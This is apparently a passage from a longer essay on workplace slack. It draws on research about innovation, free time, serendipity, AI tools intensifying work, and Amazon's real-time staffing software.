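The value of an experiment is much harder to forecast than the value of a buffer, which can be estimated from past delays, so it is difficult to say how much slack experiments deserve. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied this question in 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. They defined slack as resources beyond the necessary minimum and found an inverted-U relationship, with innovation highest in departments that had a moderate amount of slack and lower in those that had very little or a great deal.

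Nohria and Gulati explain the curve by two mechanisms. More slack leads to more experiments, but it also weakens the discipline that managers apply to them. In their 1997 article, they write that too little slack discourages any project whose success is uncertain, while too much breeds complacency and lax controls. As a toy model, let s measure slack from 0 to 1, let the number of experiments grow in proportion to s, and let the share that managers bring to a useful end be 1 − s. The number of useful results is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is zero at both extremes and highest at one half. If discipline fades more slowly at first, so that the share is 1 − s², the peak moves to 0.58. Together the mechanisms imply a peak, but a manager would need to know how strong each one is to find it.

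The evidence comes from a survey, so it depends on what people said about their own departments. The survey covered just two companies, so the 1997 article's claim that an intermediate level of slack is best in any organizational setting seems too confident. Departments with successful projects may also receive bigger budgets as a reward, in which case innovation would be producing the slack.

Later studies mostly use company accounts, which widens the sample but changes the meaning of slack. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (Carnes, Xu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual three types. Available slack, such as cash, and recoverable slack, such as excess overhead, roughly match the unabsorbed and absorbed kinds. Potential slack is the capacity to borrow, which researchers often infer from the ratio of debt to equity.

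Some of this work still finds an inverted U. *Does Slack Impact Innovation Productivity?* (2024) followed 449 manufacturing firms for six years and measured how much extra revenue was associated with increased research spending. It found an inverted U for available slack and no significant relationship for the other two types. *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* (2015) grouped 437 manufacturers by their combinations of slack. Innovation was higher in firms with moderately high levels of all three types and lowest in firms short of all three. Firms with different combinations sometimes had similar levels of innovation, which is evidence against a single best combination.

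In *Slack Resources and Firm Performance*, Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found that firms with more slack of any of the three types tended to perform better financially. Carnes and colleagues note that results published since then have been mixed. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert add that national institutions limit what managers can do with slack, so the same reserves may have different effects in different countries.

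Much of the positive relationship could run the other way, because profitable firms accumulate cash and can borrow more easily. If slack caused later success, performance should be at least as clearly related to slack in an earlier year as to slack in the same year. Daniel and colleagues expected the earlier measure to show a stronger relationship, but for recoverable and potential slack it did not. Slack could still improve performance, since some effects may appear within months, but this result removes one of the better reasons to believe it does.

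The 2024 study used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself in other years. This controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a well-run laboratory, but a good year can still raise both a firm's cash and the return on its research. Carnes and colleagues asked what firms do with their slack. They found that part of the relationship between slack and performance runs through competitive behavior, meaning roughly how many moves a firm makes against its rivals and how varied those moves are. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the idea that unused resources do little good by themselves. But the evidence is correlational, and successful firms may be able to afford both the reserves and the moves.

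Slack can also do harm by hiding problems. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that slack, by shielding a firm from adversity, can mute outside signals that the firm needs to notice. If reserves cover a shortfall, the firm may start looking for a solution late. At St. John's, an emergency room that was always free would have hidden a steady rise in emergencies until it suddenly filled up. The hospital could avoid this by recording how often it used the room, which would cost far less than removing the reserve.

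These company-level measures capture little of the slack in a working day. A firm with plenty of cash and no debt has a great deal of slack by these definitions, but its warehouse managers may still time every bathroom trip. Nohria and Gulati studied departments, which are closer to daily work, so their result is more relevant to a scheduler that decides whether a team has a free afternoon. Separate evidence covers what individuals do with free time.

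### Managers who use up the slack

Many economists doubt that slack goes to buffers and experiments. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms rarely produce as cheaply as they could, because people under little pressure don't work as hard or as effectively as they might. He called the shortfall X-inefficiency. As part of his evidence, he cited some factories that had raised output considerably by reorganizing the work, without new equipment. On this view, what looks like a reserve in a firm under little pressure is mostly lost effort and wouldn't be available in an emergency.

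Michael Jensen's 1986 article on free cash flow is about the money a firm has left after funding every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers would often prefer to spend it on growth, since a larger firm brings them more power and pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which earned enormous sums after prices rose in the 1970s and spent much of the money on unprofitable exploration and on businesses it did not understand. He favored debt as a remedy because interest payments commit the cash in advance. In the terms of the later studies, he wanted firms to use up their potential slack so that managers could not waste their available slack.

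"Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, is closer to an experiment than the studies of company accounts are. American states had passed laws, mostly in the 1980s, that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare plants in the same place whose managers had different degrees of protection. Protected managers raised wages, especially for white-collar workers, and both closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers used the relief from pressure mainly to avoid trouble.

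This is good evidence against the idea that less pressure reliably produces more innovation. But the laws changed the threat that managers faced and not their resources, so the evidence doesn't measure the effect of a buffer or a research budget. The higher wages, like pleasant offices, were waste only from the shareholders' point of view. The fall in productivity is harder to excuse, because the plants got less out of what they used. A hospital that keeps a room free under a 60 percent limit, with a committee checking how surgeons use it, has a very different kind of slack from a manager whom nobody can remove, because somebody can see what the hospital's slack is for and take it back.

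### Relief from competition

In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the opposite case about pressure. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye in three steps. A complete eye would be an enormous advantage, but the first two parts are useless alone, and each part raises an animal's food needs by 1 percent. If the fittest animal always survives and the least fit always dies, every animal with only the first part dies, and no eye ever evolves. If luck plays a larger role, some of these animals survive long enough for a descendant to evolve the second part and then the third.

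A reader's comment under the essay compares slack to temperature in physics, and simulated annealing, a common computer search method, can make the comparison exact. The program usually accepts improvements, but it also accepts a loss of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature the programmer sets. Suppose the first two parts of the eye each bring a loss of 1 unit and the complete eye brings a gain of 20.

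- At a temperature of 0.2, the chance of accepting both losses in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so the search almost never reaches the eye.
- At a temperature of 2, the chance is 37 percent, and the search will then hardly ever give up a gain of 20.
- At a temperature of 50, it finds the eye easily and accepts the loss of it 67 percent of the time.

Alexander draws the same conclusion about evolution. Without any competition, a few animals may evolve eyes by chance, but the eyes won't spread. His argument therefore agrees with the inverted U, although he explains the decline differently. Nohria and Gulati attribute it to weaker discipline over projects, while Alexander attributes it to the lack of any selection for better results once they exist.

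No animal can choose to compete less, since its rivals would replace it. Slack of this kind needs a second level of competition, between groups with different rules that bind their members. Alexander's example is academic tenure. A researcher whose job is reviewed every year does best to publish fashionable papers, even if a slower program might lead to something important. A university that competes for reputation over decades can give its researchers time. He also describes how tariffs protected Japanese carmakers while they developed their methods after the Second World War, and how Bell Labs made discoveries while its parent company had a monopoly. The carmakers then had to sell in an American market that was open enough for better cars to win. By contrast, Xerox, another monopolist with a famous laboratory, invented the personal computer but failed to bring it to market first.

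These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. Alexander chose them because they fit, he calls one of his historical examples ungrounded speculation, and for every protected industry that caught up there may be several that never did. The same reader's comment raises a more serious objection, that people in an organization decide how to use relief from competition, whereas in evolution it gives random mutation more room. A tenured researcher with no interest in research may play video games, and a monopolist may buy a yacht. If managers have no particular wish to build anything, this reasoning would predict the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

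The analogy seems to hold where an improvement requires several steps, the early steps make results worse, and someone wants to take them and will face a test at the end. It is weaker where people can predict the eventual gains. Investors can fund a factory that will lose money for years because they can estimate what it will earn afterwards, and an optimizer with a long horizon could do the same without relief from competition. But nobody can reliably estimate the value of a research program whose result is unknown, and records of past projects omit the ones that a tight budget ruled out. The discoveries those projects might have produced are missing from the data, as rare shocks are, so a system that learns from past returns will tend to underfund such research.

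The trial at St. John's involved a similar small gap. Everyone at the hospital competed for operating rooms, and the trauma surgeons had to give up guaranteed time for an arrangement that might not work. They agreed because the hospital promised to return that time if the trial failed.

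## Unstructured time and chance meetings

Scheduled college breaks give students more free time for reasons largely unrelated to their ideas, so researchers can use them to study what free time produces. In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) compared the break calendars of 200 leading American colleges with 165,410 projects launched between 2009 and 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to new ventures. They checked whether a city had more launches in weeks when a college within five miles of its center was on break, allowing for lasting differences between cities and for anything that affected the whole country in a particular week.

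A break added 0.024 project launches per city per week. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a 45 percent increase, because the average city had 0.052 launches a week. But that average covers more than 10,000 cities, most of them far from any leading college. Cities averaged about 0.40 launches in the weeks when they had a break, so the break raised launches there by only about 6 percent.

Several checks suggest that free time caused the increase, whatever its size. Breaks at engineering schools coincided with more technology projects but not more art projects, and the reverse held for art and design schools. Launches did not dip just before or after a break, which they would have if students were merely saving up finished work. Projects launched the week before a break did not attract more money during it, so the increase probably did not come from students having more time to browse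 and donate.

Launches also rose in weeks when snow unexpectedly closed a college. A snow day is too short to build much, so it probably gave people time to finish projects that were nearly ready. The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate from the weekly data is about 0.04 projects per closure, but the estimate from the yearly data is 1.2 projects per snow day, which seems too many for one free day to produce.

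### Better projects and worse ones

Agrawal and colleagues explain what students do with a break by how it changes the opportunity cost of their time, which is the value of whatever else they could be doing. In their model, an idea of quality q that receives e units of effort becomes a project worth q × e. Effort costs c × e²/2, where c is higher in term time than in a break, and every project needs some minimum effort. The best amount of effort is q/c, if that is above the minimum. Suppose c is 2 in term time and 1 in a break, and the minimum effort is 1.

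- A good idea, with a quality of 3, gets 1.5 units of effort in term time and becomes a project worth 4.5. In a break it gets 3 units and becomes a project worth 9.
- A poor idea, with a quality of 0.8, would cost at least 1 in term time and return 0.8, so the student drops it. In a break the minimum effort costs only 0.5, and the student goes ahead.

The same free time therefore improves good projects and allows bad ones to launch. The Kickstarter data fit this fairly well. When Agrawal and colleagues sorted projects into 15 groups by the money they raised, breaks increased the number of projects in the lowest group and the top seven groups, and reduced the number in the second lowest. Creators also wrote longer descriptions and posted more updates for projects they launched during a break. People with time to spare may also take more risks, which could explain part of the pattern, and the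 researchers say they can't rule this out.

Nohria and Gulati found a similar tension in firms, where more slack brought more experiments but less discipline. Kickstarter's history suggests one way to ease it. In May 2012, after some well-funded projects failed to deliver, it began requiring projects in its design and technology categories to provide more information about their creators and, for hardware, a working prototype. The share of break-time projects with large funding goals then rose in those categories relative to the rest of the site, as did the share from teams. These modest requirements seem to have discouraged weak projects but not ambitious ones.

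The study's findings on teams bear most directly on scheduling. Breaks made teamwork more likely for complex projects, which draw on several different skills, but had no clear effect on it for simple ones. A break frees a programmer and a designer at the same time, which separate free afternoons would not do. Roy's machine operators also needed shared free time for banana time, though they produced only a joke with it.

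These results come from students with whole weeks free of classes, so they offer little guidance on a two-minute pause in a warehouse. The researchers could not observe how many hours anyone spent on a project. They also note that the approaching end of the break may have helped people finish by acting as a deadline.

### Google's 20 percent time

Google's rule that engineers could spend a fifth of their time on their own projects is probably the best-known case of slack at work. Agrawal and colleagues credit it in passing with Gmail and AdSense, the company's system for placing advertisements on other people's websites. The same story appears in many management books.

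Some of the case for unstructured time rests on good evidence. In their letter to prospective shareholders for Google's 2004 stock offering, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. They said employees had used this time to build the first versions of Google News and of the part of AdSense that matches advertisements to a page's content, but that most risky projects fizzle out.

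Gmail, by contrast, began as an assigned project. Its creator, Paul Buchheit, told *Time* in 2014 that Google had asked him to build an email product. Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive who later ran Yahoo, said in 2015 that Google's "20 percent time" was really "120 percent time", because people did their own projects on top of a full job. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, wrote in *Work Rules!* (2015) that use of the policy had risen and fallen over the years.

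If Mayer is right, 20 percent time often gave people permission to work on their own projects but no free hours to do it, so they used their evenings. Either way, we can't tell from the famous products how much the rule contributed, because Google was hiring very able engineers and growing extremely fast, and nobody knows what the same people would have built without it. Google later set up Area 120, an internal program that gave selected teams up to several months free of other duties, which is closer to a college break. It wound down most of the program during the layoffs of early 2023.

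### Commuters after a strike

People often don't explore even when they are free to. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of its duration. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) followed regular commuters before, during and after the strike using data from Oyster cards, which record where passengers enter and leave the network. They defined regular commuters as people who had traveled in the morning rush on all 18 ordinary working days in a four-week period.

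Every station was open again on the third day, and most people went back to their usual route. But around one in 20 kept the route they had found during the strike, the researchers report in a shorter article, *The upside of London Tube strikes*. These people presumably preferred the new route, since the old one was available again. The new route had also been available before the strike, so they had been commuting by a worse one without knowing it.

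London's Underground map is part of the reason. It shows how the lines connect but badly distorts distances, and an earlier study found a correlation of only 0.22 between distances on the map and distances on the ground. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are 260 meters apart, yet many people pay for the 20-second ride. Larcom and colleagues found that the strike had a stronger lasting effect on commuters from areas where the map is more distorted.

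Trying a new route to work can be worthwhile even though most trials fail. Suppose an untried route has a one-in-20 chance of saving a commuter two minutes every morning, and otherwise takes five extra minutes on the day of the trial. The expected loss is about five minutes and the expected saving over 230 working days is 23 minutes, so the commuter should try it. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the effort of searching explains why so few commuters had tried other routes, and conclude that people experiment too little in normal times.

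The strike in this study, which advocates of slack sometimes cite, was nearly the opposite of slack. It took options away from commuters who had been free to experiment all along, and the benefit came from disrupting a habit. Slack might still make such experiments easier, since losing five minutes matters much less to someone who can arrive when she likes than to someone who loses pay for clocking in late.

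A good journey planner could also have told these commuters about the better routes, without a strike or any free time, so optimization could have provided much of what exploration does in this case. But a planner needs data on the alternatives. If it learns only from its users' trips and sends everyone along the route that currently scores best, it stops collecting that data. Economists have found in theoretical work on such choices that some experimentation is optimal whenever information is imperfect, so a planner with a long enough horizon would occasionally send someone along a different route.

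### Chance meetings

Serendipity is a valuable discovery or meeting that nobody was aiming for. It is difficult to study because people who learn from each other often arranged to meet to do so. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) tackled this problem in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*. They used location data from smartphones in Silicon Valley (425,000 of them, according to the UCLA Anderson Review) to estimate how often workers from different firms met in person, then checked whether the firms cited each other's patents, which they took as a sign that knowledge had passed between them.

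To separate accidental meetings from planned ones, the researchers used the firms' neighbors. For example, a chip designer might be next door to an accountant's office, and a software company across town might be next door to a dental supplier. The accountants and the dental suppliers have no technical knowledge to exchange. If they often cross paths, it is probably because of something about the two locations, such as a popular café halfway between them, and the engineers will cross paths there too. The researchers therefore considered only the variation in the engineers' meetings that their neighbors' meetings predict.

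With this method, Atkin and colleagues find that face-to-face meetings substantially increase citations, which they interpret as a benefit of serendipity. This interpretation depends on location affecting citations only by bringing people together. Well-connected sites might also exchange employees more often, and people who change jobs take ideas with them. A citation also shows that one firm's patent was relevant to another's, but it doesn't measure the value of that connection.

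*(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* avoids the first difficulty by studying 251 startups at a large American co-working hub that assigned office space at random. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology if a nearby startup already used it. The effect faded quickly with distance, and two startups more than 20 meters apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors. Social contact seems to have been the main reason for the effect.

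Both studies show the value of being near other people. Neither varied how much free time people had, so they support good buildings and shared cafés more directly than slack. It is reasonable to infer that a conversation by the coffee machine also requires a few free minutes, but a busy engineer may still learn a lot from short conversations in the elevator.

Organizers can also arrange such encounters. At Harvard Medical School, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned biomedical researchers to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), they report that sharing a session raised a pair's chance of applying together for a grant by 75 percent, but only from 0.16 percent to 0.28 percent.

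In a field experiment at a medical research symposium, described in *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) varied the opportunities for 15,817 pairs of scientists to meet. Electronic badges recorded who interacted, and the researchers followed the scientists' publications for six years to see which encounters influenced their later work. Scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. But those from the same field cited each other's work three to seven times less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors.

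An organizer who knows this can choose whom to seat together, a task well suited to an optimizer. The scientists needed an evening away from the laboratory but no unstructured time, since the symposium had a program and the gains came from its design. Such gains also appear in databases, as grant applications or papers. Keeping Ike and Sammy in the same room would not help a scheduler that arranged encounters to maximize joint papers.

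### Too little and too much free time

Free time matters to people even when they invent nothing during it, and surveys suggest that its value depends on how much they already have. In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021), Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield analyzed time diaries from 21,736 Americans. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, then leveled off, and began to fall after about five hours.

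The surveys can't establish cause, since illness or unemployment may bring both unhappiness and empty days. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which people imagined having a certain amount of free time every day for at least six months. Those who imagined three and a half hours expected to feel better than those who imagined 15 minutes, who expected stress, or seven hours, who expected to feel unproductive. Most of the disadvantage of seven hours disappeared when participants imagined spending the time on something they considered productive, such as exercise or a hobby. People are not always good at predicting their own feelings, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed their actual free time.

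The upper limit suggests that more slack isn't always better, but it has little relevance to most rosters. A worker with a half-hour lunch and two short breaks is far below five hours, so her employer's scheduler operates at the low end of the curve, where an extra half hour seems to be worth most.

*The Downside of Downtime* (Brodsky and Amabile, 2018) reports that 78 percent of the American workers surveyed sometimes had nothing to do at work because they were waiting for a task, a colleague or a machine. Brodsky and Amabile estimated that employers pay about $100 billion a year in wages for this time. In their experiments, people who expected an idle period after a task worked more slowly to fill the gap, which Brodsky and Amabile named the deadtime effect.

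The effect disappeared when participants knew that they could use the internet during the wait. This supports the distinction between being idle and having slack. People worked longer on a dull task to avoid having to sit and wait, but they had no reason to avoid time that they could use as they liked. Managers who see workers slowing down before a gap may therefore be able to solve the problem by letting them use the gap for something else, without removing it.

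*The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports 13 studies of what happens when people schedule leisure. In one, students got free coffee and cookies during final exams. Some chose an exact time for their break in advance, while others could come any time within a two-hour window. Those with an exact time enjoyed the break less. Across the studies, giving a pleasant activity a fixed start and end made it feel more like work, both beforehand and while it lasted.

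Rough plans, such as agreeing to get coffee after an exam, did not reduce the pleasure, so the harm seems to come from setting precise times. Banana time fits this, since it began whenever Ike decided to take the banana. If a scheduling system puts a ten-minute break at 10:40, workers may value it less than one at some point in the morning. But a loose window makes it harder to guarantee that friends are free together, so a designer may have to trade some of one benefit for more of the other.

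### Pauses that AI fills

All the slack discussed so far depended on somebody's decision to leave it alone. Many pauses in office work, however, have survived because they were too short or awkward to use. Suppose an analyst's day contains ten waits of three minutes and three of eight minutes. If starting another task takes ten minutes of preparation, none of the waits is long enough. If an AI tool cuts the preparation to one minute, all 13 become usable, and 54 minutes of pauses can turn into work even though no manager or scheduler has tried to remove them.

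In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley describe something like this at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025 they observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal messages, and held more than 40 long interviews with engineers, designers, product managers, researchers and operations staff. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

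People took on more kinds of work. Designers and product managers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks, often doing work that might otherwise have justified another hire. Engineers then had to review and fix their colleagues' work. Much of this help was requested informally, and no one counted it as part of the engineers' workload.

Work also spread into breaks and spare moments, as people sent prompts at lunch, in meetings, or while a file was loading. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than starting a task. Some realized only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

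Finally, employees kept more things going at once. They ran several AI agents in parallel, wrote code by hand while an AI produced another version, and revived long-postponed projects. They constantly had to check results and switch attention. Because everyone could see how much their colleagues were getting done, people came to expect faster work even where no manager had asked for it, much as mobile phones raised expectations about answering calls.

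The employees made these choices themselves and often enjoyed them, but one engineer's account suggests that some still lost something they wanted. He had expected to save time and work less, but he worked as much as before or more. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recognized the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting.

A study of one company without a comparison group can show that this happens and how, but not how common it is or how much of it AI caused. Workloads at a technology company may rise over eight months for other reasons, such as a product launch or new competition. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as still in progress, and their article gives no before-and-after measurements of hours or breaks. They also warn of later burnout and declining quality, which is plausible but goes beyond what they report observing.

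*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a large experiment that points the other way. The researchers studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI tool inside their usual software for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of workers' tasks. Microsoft, which sells the tool, employed most of the team, but the random selection makes this much stronger evidence of cause than observation at one firm.

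Both results may be right. An assistant that summarizes email saves time on a task with a natural end, while an AI that can write code makes new tasks possible. The experiment also gave the tool to individuals whose colleagues often lacked it, so it would have missed the rise in expectations that Ranganathan and Ye saw when a whole company adopted AI together. Today's agents can also do far more alone than the tools in either study, so workers can hand them more in a last prompt before lunch.

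Other studies of working hours also disagree. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations with more exposure to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Exposure measures how well AI suits an occupation's tasks, not whether a given person uses it, so other changes in those occupations could be responsible. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records and found no significant effect of chatbots on recorded hours in any of 11 occupations. But employers' records don't show when someone uses a chatbot during lunch. Measuring lost pauses would require something closer to the minute-by-minute tracking that warehouses use, which might itself reduce slack.

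So far, the change reaches a minority of workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Of those with jobs, 55 percent did not use AI for work even once a month, and a third said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all hours saved. If AI is reducing pauses on a large scale, it is probably doing so mainly among these heavy users.

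Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies set aside time for pauses, hold notifications until a natural stopping point, and protect time for conversation. They say the pauses would not slow work overall, but they have not tested this. In their example, employees pause before a major decision to produce one counterargument and one link to the organization's goals. This may well improve the decision, but it is a short task with a measured purpose and doesn't give employees a rest.

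### What scientists do with the hours they save

Scientists are an interesting comparison because they have unusual freedom over their time and a professional reason to explore. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nearly half used AI every day. The average time saving was just under seven hours a week, but this covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

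Most of the saved time went back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. About 44 percent of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent.

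The backlog of untested hypotheses behaves like the pharmacist's line. A laboratory that can run 50 experiments a year will keep up with 45 new hypotheses, but if AI raises that number to 60, the backlog grows by ten every year until somebody discards ideas or buys equipment. Making scientists faster at their desks uses up the laboratory's spare capacity. A longer list isn't necessarily bad, since it gives the laboratory more to choose from, but the study did not examine the quality of the extra hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

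The scientists estimated all of these figures themselves. The researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and Google has an interest in the results. But the finding that people reinvest the time they save is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since a company selling time savings might prefer to report that its customers worked shorter hours.

How researchers reinvest the time they save matters for discovery. Most respondents said that AI had made research in their field more ambitious, but according to Gamble, about half also said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, nearly as much as Google promised its engineers in 2004. Google's engineers, however, had a rule they could cite to justify spending those hours on something that might fail.

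## Staffing software in warehouses

Scientists can mostly decide how to spend an hour they save, but warehouse workers rarely can, because a manager usually finds them another task when their own runs out. Amazon is testing software that looks all day for workers who have run out of tasks. Business Insider described the tests in June and July 2026, drawing on internal planning documents and messages.

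Amazon calls the tool Full Facility Load Balancing. It uses forecasts of package volume and other signs of upcoming work, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). About every three minutes, it recalculates how many people each part of the building needs and compares this with how many are there. It then recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones, and a manager decides whether to move them. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* that the pilot focuses on Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to bring the tool to all its North American fulfillment centers with robots by the end of the year.

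The planning documents estimated that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labor a year, roughly the working time of 3,400 full-time employees, and $193 million, or about $28 per hour saved. The estimate presumably assumes that Amazon stops paying for those hours or uses them to replace other paid hours, since it would save nothing by paying workers to rest when they finished early. Amazon disputes the figures, saying they come from hypothetical models rather than real productivity, and says that managers stay in charge.

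If a warehouse cuts paid hours at short notice, workers have to rearrange their own time. Amazon's scheduling was under scrutiny for this before the tests became public. The Washington Post's *Senators pressure Jeff Bezos over Amazon schedules they say squeeze workers* (2025) describes a letter from one Democratic and one Republican senator, and a survey suggesting that the company's system can leave hourly staff with "volatile and unreliable schedules".

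Some of the projected saving could still be a gain in efficiency. If workers can move between stations, the stations can share a smaller reserve of spare people instead of each keeping its own, just as ten pharmacists with one line need less idle time than ten with separate lines. But moving people takes time. Suppose a lull leaves two workers idle, and walking to another station and signing in takes four minutes each way. The round trips use 16 minutes of labor. If the lull lasts an hour, moving them recovers 104 of the 120 idle minutes. If it lasts six minutes, the round trips would take longer than the 12 minutes of idle time. The software therefore has to predict how long each lull will last.

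### Managers who kept extra people

*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026) describes messages that Business Insider obtained, in which Amazon warehouse managers complained about the software. They wrote that it recommended cutting staff after brief dips in volume, took people away from urgent work, and kept managers from giving idle employees other tasks. Some workers could not receive new tasks while systems synchronized. One manager blamed the automatic staff moves for packages that kept circling the building. Another asked whether the software accounted for the fact that a man of six foot three was far better at "chasing" than a 67-year-old woman who weighed under 100 pounds.

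Some managers kept more workers in their areas than the software recommended. Others asked engineers to turn off the controls, or wanted warehouse leaders to be able to do so themselves. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to stop immediately, promising to explain later, and a product manager suspended it within minutes. According to Amazon's documents, some sites were overstaffed, and people had hidden hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes in the system.

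Amazon concluded that recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits could undermine even the best model. It planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software and to measure success in 2026 partly by a fall in manual staffing interventions. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," Amazon wrote in a document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Amazon engineer Kamnani's profile in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* credits him with a platform that plans labor for more than 100 of the company's sort centers and is also moving the organization toward "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

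Amazon called the premise of the July report incorrect. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American sites, that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the messages came from a handful of managers on a feedback channel. It also said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

### Waste or buffer

A manager who hides hours may be protecting her own numbers. If Amazon judges her area by packages per hour of labor, two extra people help her meet the target, and recording their time elsewhere keeps her ratio high but counts their hours against the rest of the building. Economists who study budgeting would recognize this as slack that survives because a division knows how little it really needs and head office has to guess.

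The same records would also fit a manager who keeps extra workers to cover for something the software has no data on, such as a conveyor that has been jamming all week or a crew full of new hires. She hides them because the system treats them as an error. If she is right, the extra workers help the whole building, but Amazon can't learn that from a falsified time record.

Hiding hours damages the data in either case. Suppose 12 people handle 1,200 packages in an hour, but the manager records two of them as working elsewhere. According to the records, each person handled 120 packages. The next time the software forecasts 1,200, it recommends ten people, who can handle only 1,000. The manager has to hide two people again, which adds another hour of misleading records.

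Amazon argued in one document that it could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. It has a point, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody learns what would have happened if she had followed it. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, nobody learns what the manager's change would have achieved.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment, published in *Management Science* in 2020, at a car parts retailer where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. They compared results when the retailer acted on the overrides with results when it kept the tool's decisions, and found that overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 percent. Overrides reduced profits on mature and declining products, which had long sales histories, but raised profits on growing products, for which the tool had little data.

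Amazon could run a similar test by accepting managers' overrides on some randomly chosen shifts and refusing them on others. It would have to assign whole shifts and measure the output of the whole building, because a worker kept in one area is missing from another. If the hidden hours are mostly waste, refusing overrides should lower costs without delaying packages. If the hours are mostly a buffer, delays should rise, especially when a machine fails or the orders are unusual. The retail experiment suggests that Amazon would find some waste and some buffer. But a short trial could easily miss the rare bad days, which would make the buffer look like waste.

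Even a long trial would miss some benefits of extra staff if it measured only packages and payroll. An extra person in an area lets everyone there slow down a little or take turns going to the bathroom. Nothing in the published messages suggests that managers kept people for this reason, but their workers may have benefited anyway. Brown (2021), an Amazon grocery worker, testified to the US Senate that her team was meant to have 30 to 40 people but operated with 28 or fewer. She asked for more people so that the team could take turns on breaks.

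### How tracking counts a pause

Brown also testified that pausing to wipe the sweat off her forehead could lead to a write-up. Amazon's formal rules allow longer pauses, according to *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders after an 18-month investigation of the company. Amazon used to count "time off task" once five minutes had passed between scans. Under its newer definitions, it records time off task only when a worker's "unknown idle time" exceeds an hour in a shift. Unknown idle time builds up when a worker is signed in but inactive, or has been signed out for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason.

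This limit is far more generous than the two or three minutes workers described in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. But managers can see idle time during the shift, and one worker told the committee that they came over to ask where she had been. The limit also applies to the total of all unexplained pauses, so a worker who has used most of it on a jammed machine has little left for herself.

Other measures leave workers less slack. Amazon gives many workers a target rate, and several told the committee that they had to seal 600 small packages an hour, or one every six seconds. It also tracks "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, counting time he spent stretching, talking to a colleague, using the bathroom or dealing with a broken machine.

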